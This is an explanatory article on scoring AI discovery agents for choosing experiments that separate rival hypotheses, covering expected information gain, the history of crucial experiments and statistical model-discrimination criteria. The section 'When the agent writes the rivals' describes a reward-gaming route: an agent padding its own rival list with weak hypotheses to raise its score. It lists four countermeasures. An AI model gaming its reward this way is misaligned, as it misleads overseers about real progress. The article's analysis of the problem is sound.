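# Rewarding experiments that discriminate between rival hypotheses, and the problem of weak rivals written by the agent itself

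## What it means to reward an experiment for separating theories

A discrimination reward is a score that an artificial intelligence (AI) agent earns for choosing an experiment on which competing hypotheses predict different outcomes. The score is high when the predictions differ sharply, and low or zero when they agree. The competing hypotheses are called rivals, and the rivals used to calculate the score make up the rival set. Discrimination rewards have roots in the old idea, from the philosophy of science, of a crucial experiment whose result decides between theories, and in statistical work on experimental design that goes back to the 1950s. The main difficulty with them arises when the agent that earns the score also writes the rivals.

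### What an AI agent for discovery does

An agent of this kind is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that proposes hypotheses, then repeatedly chooses an experiment, reads the result and revises the hypotheses. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines the task formally. Each experiment returns an outcome that depends on a hidden mechanism. The agent can run up to a fixed number of experiments and must then submit one hypothesis, which scores higher the closer it is to the mechanism. In NewtonBench, one of the test suites used in the paper, the mechanism may be an altered law of gravitation. The agent picks the masses of two bodies and the distance between them, and gets back the force.

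The last step of the cycle, revision, goes wrong surprisingly often. Yu and colleagues sorted a simple agent's failures on two test suites and found that in about a quarter of them, the agent recognised that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept it.

Some agents work with real laboratories. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, connected language models and logic-based software to robots that grow and analyse baker's yeast. The software derived 1,933 hypotheses from databases and earlier measurements, and the team evaluated nine. One of the nine linked the amino acid arginine to caffeine resistance. The robots grew yeast with arginine, with caffeine and with both, and both together cut growth by more than their separate effects would explain. The system also used data from an earlier experiment to hypothesise that a compound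 called aminoadipate protects yeast against formic acid, and a further experiment found partial protection. People still prepared stock solutions, moved some of the plates and reviewed the proposed experiments for safety. Two of the researchers told Wik (2026), in *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, that they expect such systems to augment scientists for now, not replace them.

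Nine out of 1,933 is a small fraction, so it matters a good deal which nine are chosen. Brunnsåker and colleagues write that a larger version of their system would need strict selection to get the most information from each run. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrast biology with mathematics, where a program can often check a candidate solution immediately and at almost no cost, which makes it worthwhile to generate candidates in bulk. In biology, each test is slow and expensive, and its result only partly settles the question. Automated choice of experiments is older than language models. *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions* describes an early "Robot Scientist", built by Ross King and colleagues, that proposed hypotheses about yeast genes and selected its own experiments to test them.

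### Credence, likelihood and Bayes' rule

Here, a hypothesis is a claim definite enough to imply a probability for each possible outcome of an experiment. The likelihood, written P(y | H, x), is the probability of outcome y if hypothesis H is true and the agent runs experiment x. A credence, written P(H), is the probability that someone assigns to the hypothesis itself. Credences over a full list of rivals add up to 1, so a hypothesis added to the list can gain credence only if the others lose some.

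A hypothesis can have a high likelihood and still deserve little credence. Suppose a dial reads 4.17. The hypothesis that a prankster set it to exactly 4.17 gives that reading a likelihood close to 1, but deserves very little credence.

Suppose two serious hypotheses, H1 and H2, each have credence 0.5, and two experiments can each come out positive or negative. Experiment A is hard and noisy, and a positive result has probability 0.7 if H1 is true and 0.3 if H2 is true. Experiment B is an easy, routine check that any reasonable theory passes, and a positive result has probability 0.99 under both hypotheses.

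Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise credences after a result. The new credence in a hypothesis (its posterior) is proportional to the old credence (its prior) multiplied by the likelihood that the hypothesis gave to the result. In symbols:

P(H1 | y, x) = P(H1) × P(y | H1, x) / P(y | x)

The denominator is the overall probability of the result, found by multiplying each rival's credence by its likelihood and adding the products. Dividing by it makes the new credences add up to 1 again.

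Suppose the agent runs experiment A and the result is positive. Prior times likelihood is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for H1 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for H2. These sum to 0.5, the overall probability of a positive result, so the credence in H1 rises to 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7 and the credence in H2 falls to 0.3. A negative result would have moved the credences by the same amount in the other direction. One run of A is weak evidence, but the posterior from each run becomes the prior for the next, so three positive results in a row would raise the credence in H1 to about 0.93.

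Experiment B leaves the credence in H1 at 0.5 whatever the result. After a positive result, both products are 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, so the credence in H1 is 0.495 / 0.99 = 0.5. A negative result doesn't change it either, because both hypotheses gave that result a probability of 0.01. Repeating B therefore doesn't help distinguish H1 from H2.

### Entropy and expected information gain

Bayes' rule applies once a result is known. Comparing experiments before running them requires a measure of uncertainty and a way to average over their possible results.

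The usual measure is Shannon entropy. It is zero when one hypothesis has all the credence, and it is highest when the credence is spread evenly. In symbols, with the sum running over all the rivals:

entropy = −Σ P(Hᵢ) × log₂ P(Hᵢ)

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Two equally credible hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty that a single yes-or-no answer can remove, and sixteen equally credible hypotheses have 4 bits. Credences of 0.7 and 0.3 give 0.881 bits. (Natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.)

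Expected information gain, or EIG, is the average drop in entropy that an experiment should bring. One takes each possible outcome in turn, applies Bayes' rule as though that outcome had occurred, and computes the entropy that would be left. One then averages these figures, giving each outcome its overall probability as a weight, and subtracts the average from the present entropy:

EIG(x) = entropy now − Σ P(y | x) × entropy after y

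The sum is over the possible outcomes. Lindley (1956) introduced the measure in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, for experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. It is now the most common objective in Bayesian experimental design, which Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) review in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*.

Before either experiment, the entropy is 1 bit. Either result of experiment A would change the credences to 0.7 and 0.3, in one order or the other, which lowers the entropy to 0.881 bits. The expected gain is therefore 1 − 0.881 = 0.119 bits. Both results of experiment B leave the entropy at 1 bit, so its expected gain is zero.

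| | Experiment A | Experiment B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a positive result if H1 is true | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| Probability of a positive result if H2 is true | 0.3 | 0.99 |
| Credence in H1 after a positive result | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Credence in H1 after a negative result | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Expected information gain | 0.119 bits | 0 bits |

A second way to calculate EIG shows why it can measure disagreement between rivals. EIG equals the current uncertainty about the outcome minus the average uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew which hypothesis was true. In A, a positive result has an overall probability of 0.5, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Someone who knew the true hypothesis would still face odds of 0.7 to 0.3, or 0.881 bits, so the difference is again 0.119. EIG therefore measures only the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which hypothesis is right. A coin toss has one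 bit of uncertainty but an EIG of zero, because H1 and H2 both give heads a probability of one half.

EIG also depends on the credences. With the same likelihoods, experiment A would have an EIG of only 0.044 bits if H1 already had credence 0.9. Statisticians have other formulas for measuring how much hypotheses disagree, and some of them don't use credences.

### Turning the score into a reward

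In reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, software scores what a model does. This score is the reward, and the software uses it to adjust the model's weights, the internal parameters that determine its behaviour. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, trained models this way on the game of 20 Questions. The possible hidden things are the rival hypotheses, each question is an experiment, and the yes-or-no reply is the outcome. The model tries several questions from the same position, the software scores each try, and the update makes the above-average tries more likely. Part of the score is the question's expected information gain (EIG), and the rest depends on whether and how quickly the model goes on to name the hidden thing.

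A score can also steer an agent without any training. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, in which language models write a set of candidate mechanisms. While confidence in the leading candidate is low, the software picks experiments on which the candidates' predictions diverge most.

Rewarding an experiment before its result is known gives the agent early feedback on its choice, whereas a reward for a correct final theory comes late and does little to identify which of many choices deserved the credit. Hartmann and colleagues add the EIG term for this reason, to give feedback on every question. Waiting for the result also mixes the quality of the choice with the quality of its execution. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* that a single reward falls both when the agent selects the wrong experiment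 and when the laboratory carries out the right one badly, so the reward alone doesn't show which to fix. A score computed in advance also lets the agent compare a hundred experiments and run only one.

A reward for the realised drop in entropy also depends on luck. In the earlier case, where H1 has credence 0.9 and the agent runs experiment A, a positive result cuts the entropy by 0.20 bits. A negative result, which has a probability of about one in three, lowers H1 to 0.79 and raises the entropy by 0.26 bits. The agent would then be penalised for a sensible experiment because its result made the agent less certain. Rewarding the expected gain removes that noise. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rewards in the same guessing game, using its own formula for the realised gain. Models trained on the expected gain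 asked more informative questions and solved more games about animals, plants and countries, though not about celebrities.

AutoDiscovery, which Agarwal, Adamson and McCallum (2026) examine and modify in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, rewards the shift in a language model's belief after the model has seen the evidence, so its reward depends partly on actual results. An expected gain, by contrast, is calculated before the experiment, entirely from a list of hypotheses, their credences and their likelihoods. Rainforth and colleagues acknowledge that this method works only as well as the underlying model matches reality. Kriz and colleagues ran into a simple case of this when they trained a model with a list that contained only mammals. The question "Is it a mammal?" earned about zero, as experiment B does, although it is a very good question to ask about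 animals in general.

### When the agent writes the rivals

In some current systems, the agent supplies the list of hypotheses. Language models in Kabra and colleagues' system write the hypotheses, and the disagreement among these hypotheses guides the choice of experiment. In the training method of Hartmann and colleagues, the model being trained produces both the candidate answers and the likelihoods used to compute its own EIG reward. Such an agent can raise its score by finding a better experiment or by adding a weak rival, a hypothesis that no informed person would take seriously and that an easy test refutes. With a weak rival on the list, even experiment B can earn a reward, although it does not help decide between H1 and H2.

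There are four main responses to the problem of weak rivals. One is to fix the rival set outside the agent, for instance from the published literature, so that the agent chooses experiments but cannot change the list. Another lets the list grow but weights each rival by its credence, so an absurd hypothesis has little influence on the score. A third has a separate agent write the rivals and rewards it for producing the strongest alternatives it can find. The fourth uses no named rivals and tests a hypothesis on its own by trying to refute it.

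## The case for experiments that decide between theories, and Duhem's objection

The idea of an experiment that decides between theories goes back at least to the English philosopher Francis Bacon. In *The new Organon* (1620), he writes of "Instances of the Fingerpost", named after the signposts that stand where roads fork. The Latin term, *instantia crucis*, is the origin of the phrase "crucial experiment". An investigator needs such an instance when two or more possible causes usually occur together, so that nobody can tell which produces the effect. The instance is a case in which they don't occur together. Bacon thought that a few of these cases turn up by accident, but that investigators have to seek out most of them.

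One of Bacon's examples concerns weight. Either heavy bodies tend towards the centre of the earth by their own nature, or the mass of the earth attracts them, in which case the pull should weaken with distance. He proposed taking two clocks that keep the same time, one driven by lead weights and the other by a spring, and carrying the weight-driven clock up a high steeple and then down a deep mine. If it ran slower than the spring clock on the steeple and faster in the mine, attraction would be the cause.

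Bacon had more trouble with the tides. Either the sea moves from side to side, like water in a shaken basin, or it rises and sinks in place. If it moves from side to side, high tide on one shore of the Atlantic should coincide with low tide on the other. Travellers reported high tide in Florida and Spain at the same time, but Bacon saw that this didn't rule out side-to-side motion, because water driven in from the Indian Ocean could flood both shores at once. He extended the test to the Pacific. If Peru and China also had high tide at that moment, no sea would be left to supply the water, and the side-to-side theory would fail. He noted that even this conclusion would rest on the assumption that the earth stands still.

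### What naming rivals protects against

Earlier in the book, Bacon complains that a few striking facts fill people's imagination, and they then assume everything else is similar. He thinks the mind examines distant and dissimilar cases only when strict rules force it to. A signpost experiment is one way to force it, because the investigator has to find a case where the obvious explanation and its rival predict different results.

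The American geologist Chamberlin described a more personal danger in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890). People who offer an original explanation grow fond of it, as parents do of a child. Without noticing, they dwell on the facts that fit and neglect the ones that don't, until the theory looks overwhelmingly established. Calling the theory provisional doesn't prevent this, because its author will hold it in a "lovingly tentative" way. Chamberlin's remedy was for the investigator to develop every tenable explanation from the start, and so have less reason to favour one.

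The rival hypotheses have to be "tenable" because someone who adopts three absurd hypotheses alongside a cherished one still has a favourite, and the method has not helped them. Language models may also need protection against favouring one hypothesis, since the agents in Yu and colleagues' tests sometimes held on to hypotheses that the evidence contradicted.

Geologists of Chamberlin's day disagreed over whether the basins of the Great Lakes were old river valleys, hollows cut by glaciers or places where the earth's crust had sagged. Chamberlin thought that all three causes had contributed and that the real task was to measure how much. A discrimination reward based on credences that add up to 1 needs hypotheses that exclude one another, so someone would first have to restate the rivals as different mixtures, such as "mostly ice" and "mostly old valleys".

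Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, joined Chamberlin's family of hypotheses to Bacon's signposts. Platt, a biophysicist at the University of Chicago, wanted to explain why molecular biology and high-energy physics were advancing so much faster than other fields. His answer was that researchers there applied the same steps to every problem, explicitly and regularly:

1. Devise alternative hypotheses.
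2. Devise a crucial experiment, or several, with possible outcomes that will each exclude one or more of the hypotheses, as nearly as possible.
3. Carry out the experiment so as to get a clean result.
4. Return to the first step with finer hypotheses about the possibilities that remain. (Platt numbers this step 1′.)

For example, after James Watson and Francis Crick proposed in 1953 that DNA is a double helix, biologists could ask whether its two strands stay together or separate when a cell divides. Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl labelled DNA with isotopes of different density and found that the strands separate, which raised the next question.

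Platt hoped the method would protect scientists from quarrels as well as from bias. Refuting a scientist's only theory means defeating the scientist, but scientists who each hold several theories can test them against one another. The method should also save time. Platt quotes the physicist Leo Szilard, who told a conference in 1958 that there were only about five ways cells could make proteins, and that a few experiments would distinguish them. If scientists didn't think this through first, Szilard said, the work could take fifty years.

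Platt's evidence for these claims is thin. He describes successes that he picked himself, concedes that every field has some crucial experiments, and doesn't compare laboratories that use the method with similar ones that don't. He wrote that scientists must choose their hypotheses cleverly, but his steps include no check on the quality of the alternatives. He suggests asking of any experiment which hypothesis it could disprove. This test is similar to a discrimination reward, and an experiment that disproves a foolish hypothesis passes it.

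### Does light travel faster or slower in water?

In the early nineteenth century physicists had two main theories of light. Isaac Newton's followers held the emission theory, or particle theory, which said that luminous bodies throw out tiny, very fast particles. Followers of Christiaan Huygens, Thomas Young and Augustin Fresnel held that light is a wave in a medium called the ether. Both theories explained refraction, the bending of light as it enters water, but they made opposite assumptions about the speed of light in water.

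In the particle theory, water attracts the particles as they reach its surface. The pull acts at right angles to the surface, so it speeds up their motion into the water and leaves their sideways motion unchanged. The path becomes steeper and the particles travel faster. In the wave theory, the part of a slanting wave that enters the water first slows down before the rest does, and this swings the wave round in the same direction. Samueli (2009), in *Foucault et la mesure de la vitesse de la lumière*, gives the two formulas. If i is the angle between the ray and the perpendicular in air, and r is the angle in water, then:

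particle theory: sin i / sin r = speed in water / speed in air

wave theory: sin i / sin r = speed in air / speed in water

For water, the ratio on the left is about 4/3. Light should therefore travel a third faster in water than in air if the particle theory is right, and a quarter slower if the wave theory is right.

In 1838, François Arago proposed a test of the nature of light, which Foucault quotes at length in *Sur les vitesses relatives de la lumière dans l'air et dans l'eau* (1853). Two points of light, one above the other, flash at the same instant in front of a mirror that spins about a thousand times a second. Light from the upper point goes through a tube of water, and light from the lower point goes through air. The mirror turns slightly between the two arrivals, so one image appears to the left or right of the other, depending on which light arrived first. Arago wrote that one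 result would mean light is a body and the other that it is a wave. The mirror could throw each flash in any direction, so he would have needed many observers with telescopes, all waiting for a flash to happen to reach one of them.

Léon Foucault solved this with a fixed, curved mirror that sent the light back to the spinning one. The spinning mirror turned a little during the round trip, so the returning image shifted in proportion to the travel time, and it always appeared where a single observer could see it. A small steam turbine drove the spinning mirror, which was 14 millimetres across, at up to 800 turns a second. Foucault set up two paths, one through air alone and one through a tube of water, and viewed both images through one eyepiece. The air path gave a white image and the water path gave a green one.

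In Foucault's worked example, each path is 4 metres long, the tube holds 3 metres of water and the mirror turns 500 times a second. The white image then shifts by 0.375 millimetres. The green image should shift by 0.469 millimetres if light slows down in water, as the wave theory requires, and by about 0.305 millimetres if it speeds up, as the particle theory requires. Foucault only had to see which image shifted more, and the green one always did. He announced the result in April 1850, and his rival Hippolyte Fizeau succeeded with the same test six weeks later. Foucault concluded that the particle theory was incompatible with the facts.

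### Duhem's two objections

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem used Foucault's experiment to argue that crucial experiments are impossible in physics ("Physical Theory and Experiment," a chapter of *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, 1906).

Duhem argued first that an experiment tests a group of assumptions together. The claim that light consists of particles doesn't alone imply anything about its speed in water. To get a prediction, Newton's followers had to add assumptions about how water acts on the particles. When the prediction fails, physicists learn that at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which one. Duhem thought physicists could have built a particle theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had cared to try. Samueli likewise concludes that the result refutes only the particle theory's account of refraction.

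Physicists have proposed such rescues in practice. Duhem describes an experiment by O. Wiener on polarised light, whose vibrations keep to one direction. F. E. Neumann's claim about that direction implied that light and dark bands would appear in certain conditions. Wiener produced the conditions, saw no bands and declared the claim false. But he had also assumed that brightness depends on the kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that one could keep Neumann's claim by linking brightness to potential energy instead.

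Duhem's other objection would stand even if physicists were certain of every background assumption. Refuting one theory proves its rival only if there is no third possibility. Two contradictory statements in geometry exclude a third, but a physicist "is never sure he has exhausted all the imaginable assumptions". Duhem wrote that Arago's choice between light as a body and light as a wave in the ether was incomplete, because James Clerk Maxwell later explained light as an electrical disturbance.

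Maxwell's theory still makes light a kind of wave, so a better example is the conclusion physicists had reached by the mid-1920s, that light has both wave and particle properties. Arago's list didn't include that option, and Dugas (1937), in *Physical method according to Duhem*, accordingly sided with Duhem against Arago.

Duhem still thought that physicists should sometimes give up a theory. Jean-Baptiste Biot had defended the particle theory for years by adding corrections and extra hypotheses, and he stopped after Foucault's experiment. Biot could have continued without making a logical error, but Duhem thought that doing so would have been unreasonable. Duhem called the faculty behind such judgments "good sense", and admitted that it is vague and that both sides usually claim to have it. He added that vanity clouds it by making physicists too lenient with their own systems and too harsh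 with other people's, which is close to Chamberlin's complaint.

### Replies from Lakatos and the Bayesians

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, accepted much of this in the 1970s but thought that scientists could still choose rationally between theories over time. In his account, scientists work within research programmes, each with a hard core of claims that its supporters decide to protect and auxiliary assumptions that they are willing to change. No single failed prediction overthrows a core. Supporters no longer have good reason to stay when, over the years, their changes only explain away failed predictions while a rival programme keeps predicting new facts. Scientists then call some earlier experiment crucial in hindsight.

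Uranus and Mercury illustrate why the verdict may have to wait. Both strayed from the paths that astronomers had calculated from Newton's theory, and the philosopher Donald Gillies points out that the two problems looked much alike. Scientists solved the first by changing an auxiliary assumption, since an unknown planet, Neptune, was pulling on Uranus, but they solved the second by replacing Newton's theory with Einstein's. Foucault's case also fits Lakatos's account fairly well, because the particle theory was already in decline by 1850. The historian of science William Whewell described Newton's explanation of refraction as the last remnant of the theory.

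Hindsight, however, is little help to someone who has to choose an experiment now, or to software that must score the choice before the result is in. Bayesian philosophers offer a quicker method, which uses Bayes' rule to calculate how much each assumption should be blamed for a failed prediction. Jon Dorling worked out this approach in a well-known 1979 paper.

Suppose that in 1850 the particle theory has two versions. In Newton's version, water attracts the particles and speeds them up. In the second, water acts on them in some other way that nobody has worked out, so we assign a probability of one half to light travelling slower in water. The table shows how Foucault's result should affect a neutral physicist and a committed supporter of particles, using invented credences.

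| Hypothesis | Likelihood of "slower in water" | Neutral physicist, before → after | Supporter of particles, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particles, Newton's version | 0 | 0.40 → 0 | 0.60 → 0 |
| Particles, some other version | 0.5 | 0.10 → 0.09 | 0.30 → 0.60 |
| Waves | 1 | 0.50 → 0.91 | 0.10 → 0.40 |

Both physicists must give up Newton's version. The neutral one is now nearly sure that light is waves, while the supporter's credence in particles falls only from 0.9 to 0.6, all of it now on the other version. The supporter has broken no rule of probability. The supporter mostly blames the assumption about attraction, while the neutral physicist mostly blames the particle theory itself.

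This answers Duhem's first objection by replacing an appeal to good sense with a calculation that others can check. But the calculation doesn't supply the starting credences, or the likelihood of one half for a theory that nobody has worked out. It also doesn't answer his second objection, because credences over the listed theories still add up to 1, so the wave theory gains credence even if the true theory is one nobody has thought of yet.

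### Crucial relative to a list

Duhem accepted that Foucault's experiment decides between Newton's optics and Huygens's when each is taken as a complete system, with all its assumptions. If these two systems are the only candidates and each has credence 0.5, the expected information gain is the full 1 bit. With the neutral physicist's list of three, the same experiment has an expected gain of 0.89 bits out of an initial uncertainty of 1.36 bits, and some doubt remains whatever the result.

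An experiment is therefore crucial only relative to a list of rivals, and a poor list can make almost any experiment crucial. If the only rival to the wave theory were the hypothesis that water blocks light completely, and each had credence 0.5, looking through a glass of water would also give 1 bit of information.

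## How statisticians score an experiment's power to separate models

Since the 1960s, statisticians and chemical engineers have devised formulas that score every possible experiment by how well it would separate rival hypotheses. A typical user is an engineer who has several equations for the course of a reaction. All of them fit the data so far, and each further run of the reactor takes time and money. Statisticians call each rival a model, meaning a hypothesis written as an equation. A model usually has a few adjustable numbers, called parameters, which the engineer estimates by fitting the equation to data.

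### Squared differences between predictions

Olofsson, Hebing and colleagues (2018), in *GPdoemd*, describe a proposal by Hunter and Reiner (1965) as possibly the earliest such formula on record. Hunter and Reiner fitted two models to the data already in hand and then ran the experiment on which the fitted models differed most. Later authors extended the score to longer lists by adding up the squared differences over every pair of models:

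HR(x) = Σ (fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x))²

Here fᵢ(x) is the outcome that model i predicts for experiment x. If an experiment measures several quantities, the user also chooses scaling factors so that differences in different units, such as degrees and grams, can be added.

The formula works for experiments A and B from the earlier example if a positive result counts as 1 and a negative result as 0, because each hypothesis then predicts an average equal to its probability of a positive result. Experiment A scores (0.7 − 0.3)² = 0.16, and experiment B scores (0.99 − 0.99)² = 0.

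Engineers still use this score widely because it is simple, but it ignores noise. In a third experiment, C, a positive result has probability 0.4 under H1 and is impossible under H2. C also scores 0.16, but a single positive result in C would rule out H2, which no result in A can do. The expected information gain (EIG) of C is 0.236 bits, about twice A's 0.119 bits.

### Box and Hill's bound on the change in entropy

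Box and Hill (1967), in *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models*, took account of how noisy the measurements are and how uncertain each model's predictions are. They wanted to choose the experiment with the largest expected drop in entropy, which is the EIG. Calculating it involved a difficult integral, so they used a simpler quantity that is never smaller than the EIG:

BH(x) = Σ pᵢ pⱼ [KL(i, j) + KL(j, i)]

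The sum again runs over every pair of models, and pᵢ is the current credence in model i. KL(i, j), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models' likelihoods are. It is the average, over outcomes weighted by their probabilities under model i, of the logarithm of the ratio of model i's likelihood to model j's.

In experiment A, a positive result is 0.7/0.3 times as likely under H1 as under H2, and the base-2 logarithm of that ratio is 1.222. For a negative result the logarithm is −1.222. The divergence of H1 from H2 is the average of these logarithms under H1, 0.7 × 1.222 − 0.3 × 1.222 = 0.489 bits, and the divergence in the other direction is the same. With credences of 0.5 each, the score is the product of the credences times the sum of the two divergences, or 0.25 × 0.978 = 0.244 bits. Experiment B scores zero.

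When the measurement errors follow a bell curve with the same variance σ² under both models, the expression in square brackets becomes (fᵢ − fⱼ)² / σ², in nats. Box and Hill's score is then Hunter and Reiner's squared difference, divided by the noise variance and weighted by the credences. The experimenter runs the highest-scoring experiment, updates the credences, and repeats until one model has nearly all the credence or the budget runs out.

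Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968), in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, thought it strange to maximise an upper bound on the gain, since a high bound doesn't guarantee a high gain. In experiment A the bound is twice the true gain. In experiment C the true gain is 0.236 bits, but the bound is infinite because H1 allows an outcome that H2 rules out.

Meeter and colleagues also pointed out that the score can lead to experiments about hypotheses that earlier data have almost ruled out. A pair that includes such a hypothesis has a small weight (the product of the two credences), but its divergence has no upper limit and can more than make up for this. For instance, a pair with a weight of 0.005 adds more to the score than a pair with a weight of 0.25 if its divergence is over fifty times as large.

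Box and Hill's procedure did fairly well in simulations. In one by Meeter and colleagues, which involved finding the one biased coin among three by choosing which to toss next, it needed 140 tosses on average. Herman Chernoff's procedure, which involves choosing each toss with the worst alternative in mind, as if the leading hypothesis were true, needed 201, and a modified version of it needed 115.

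### Allowing for uncertain predictions, and discarding models

Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti (1983) found that the credences in Box and Hill's procedure depend on the order of the data, so two laboratories that process the same measurements in different orders could end up with different credences. This happens because the procedure approximates each model's predictions. With exact use of Bayes' rule, the order wouldn't matter.

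Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti left the credences out. For a single measured quantity, their score is:

BF(x) = Σ [2σ² + (fᵢ − fⱼ)²] / (σᵢ² + σⱼ²)

In this formula σ² is the variance of the measurement noise. The variance σᵢ² is larger because it also includes the uncertainty in model i's prediction that comes from not knowing its parameters exactly.

Suppose two models make predictions 3 units apart and the noise has variance 1. If the models' parameters are known exactly, the BF score is (2 + 9) / 2 = 5.5. If uncertain parameters add a variance of 4 to each prediction, the score falls to (2 + 9) / 10 = 1.1. Hunter and Reiner's score is 9 in both cases. With two models, a BF score that isn't clearly above 1 means the experiment cannot separate them, and if no available experiment does better, the engineer can stop experimenting.

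They also changed how to choose between the models afterwards. If a model is correct, its errors should look like measurement noise, so the sum of its squared errors divided by σ² should follow a chi-squared distribution. With 12 measurements and 2 fitted parameters, a correct model's sum should be around 10 and would exceed 23.2 only one time in a hundred. The engineer discards any model whose errors are too large by this test.

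Box and Hill's credences always add up to 1, so some model always ranks highest, even if every model fits badly. The chi-squared test checks each model separately and can reject all of them.

### Letting the rival refit itself

The scores so far treat each model's predictions as settled before the experiment, apart from some uncertainty. But a model with adjustable parameters can adapt to new data, and a large difference between two predictions may disappear once someone refits the losing model. Atkinson and Fedorov (1975) built this into their score, called T-optimality. They assumed that one model is true, with known parameters, and let the rival choose whatever parameters bring it closest to the true model on the planned experiments:

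T(design) = min over θ of Σ wₖ [f₁(xₖ) − f₂(xₖ, θ)]²

A design is a plan for a set of experiments. It specifies the settings xₖ and the share wₖ of the runs at each setting. The symbol θ stands for the rival's parameters. The experimenter chooses the design that makes this smallest remaining difference as large as possible.

An example in Dette and Titoff's *Optimal Discrimination Designs* (2009) shows why refitting matters. The true model is the curve 1 + x + x³, the rival is any straight line, and x can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. Suppose earlier data from near x = 0 suggested the line 1 + x. The curve and this line are furthest apart at the two ends, where they differ by 1, so under Hunter and Reiner's rule the experimenter would measure there. But the line 1 + 2x passes through both end points of the curve, so experiments at the ends alone could not distinguish the two models, and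 their T-score is zero.

The line that stays closest to the curve over the whole range is 1 + 1.75x, which misses by 0.25 at x = −1, −½, ½ and 1. One of the best designs puts a sixth of the runs at each end and a third at each inner point. No line can then get the average squared difference below 0.25² = 0.0625, and no other design would give a higher minimum. Dette and Titoff prove that, in general, the highest possible T-score equals the square of the largest gap left by the rival's best approximation. They also show that, for small departures from the simpler model, such designs maximize a standard test's chance of detecting the difference.

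H1 and H2 have no adjustable parameters, so experiments A and B keep their scores of 0.16 and 0. If H2 allowed any probability of a positive result between 0.3 and 0.6, experiment A's T-score would fall to (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01. A rival vague enough to match any result would reduce the score to zero.

### Which model to assume true

T-optimality requires the experimenter to choose the true model in advance, and the choice can matter a great deal. If the straight line is taken as true and the rival is any cubic curve, every design has a T-score of zero, because a cubic whose x² and x³ terms are zero is itself a straight line. In *A design criterion for symmetric model discrimination based on nominal confidence sets*, Harman and Müller (2017) object that choosing the true model in advance runs against the purpose of the experiment, and they propose a score that treats both models alike.

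A design can also perform poorly if the parameter values assumed in computing it are wrong. In *Robust T-optimal Discriminating Designs*, Dette, Melas and Shpilev (2013) compared two curves that describe how a response rises with dose, one starting at zero and the other with an adjustable baseline. If the true baseline were −1, the best design for a baseline of −0.25 would achieve less than 15% of the best possible T-score for some values of another parameter. One remedy is to average the score over a range of plausible parameter values.

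Dette, Melas and Guchenko (2018) explain in *Bayesian T-optimal discriminating designs* that each parameter value in the average acts like an additional model. A short list of models can therefore turn into more than 200 comparisons, and they had to develop a new algorithm to handle them. They also describe two ways of scoring a design when there are several rivals. Atkinson and Fedorov used the smallest T-score among the rivals, so the score depends on the rival that is hardest to separate from the true model. Other statisticians add up the T-scores over all pairs, weighting each comparison by how much it matters.

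The squared difference in the T-score suits measurement errors that follow a bell curve with constant variance. Counts and yes-or-no results behave differently. López-Fidalgo, Tommasi and Trandafir (2007) therefore replaced the squared difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and kept the refitting step:

KL-score(design) = min over θ of Σ wₖ KL(model 1 at xₖ, model 2 at xₖ with θ)

In *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization*, Mogalle, Seufert and colleagues (2022) regard this score as an important advance on the T-score because it can handle other kinds of error. With bell-curve errors of constant variance, it ranks designs exactly as the T-score does. For experiment A it gives 0.489 bits, the one-way divergence calculated earlier. Statisticians have since extended this score too. In *Optimal design of experiments for model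 discrimination*, Tommasi (2024) covers a version that averages over parameter values and another for more than two models.

### Model lumping and Akaike weights

When there are more than two models, an experiment can score highly by separating them into two groups, even though it doesn't separate the models within either group. Engineers call this model lumping. Suppose four equally credible models predict how many degrees a mixture will warm, and the thermometer's errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree. In one possible test the models predict 0, 0, 30 and 30 degrees, and in another 0, 10, 20 and 30.

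The second test would almost certainly identify the best of the four models, while the first can only narrow the choice to two. But in the first test, four pairs of models make predictions that differ by the full 30 degrees, compared with only one pair in the second. Hunter and Reiner's score squares the differences, which gives large gaps more weight, so the first test scores 3,600 and the second 2,000.

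Michalik and colleagues (2010) argued that both Box and Hill's score and Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti's score have this fault. They proposed one based on Akaike weights, which statisticians use to compare how well models fit the data after a penalty for extra parameters. The idea is to imagine that each model in turn is true and that the experiment gives exactly the result it predicts. The weight for model i is then:

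aᵢ = 1 / Σⱼ exp[−(fᵢ − fⱼ)² / (2σᵢ²) + Dᵢ − Dⱼ]

D is the number of parameters in each model, and the sum over j includes model i itself, which contributes 1. Models whose predictions are very different from model i's add almost nothing to the sum, so aᵢ is close to 1 if all the other models differ this much. If another model makes the same prediction with the same number of parameters, it also contributes 1, so aᵢ is at most ½. The experiment's score is the average of these weights, with each model counted in proportion to its prior probability.

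The table compares the two tests, assuming all four models have the same number of parameters and measurement noise is the only source of uncertainty.

| Score | Predictions 0, 0, 30, 30 | Predictions 0, 10, 20, 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter and Reiner | 3,600 | 2,000 |
| Box and Hill | 225 nats | 125 nats |
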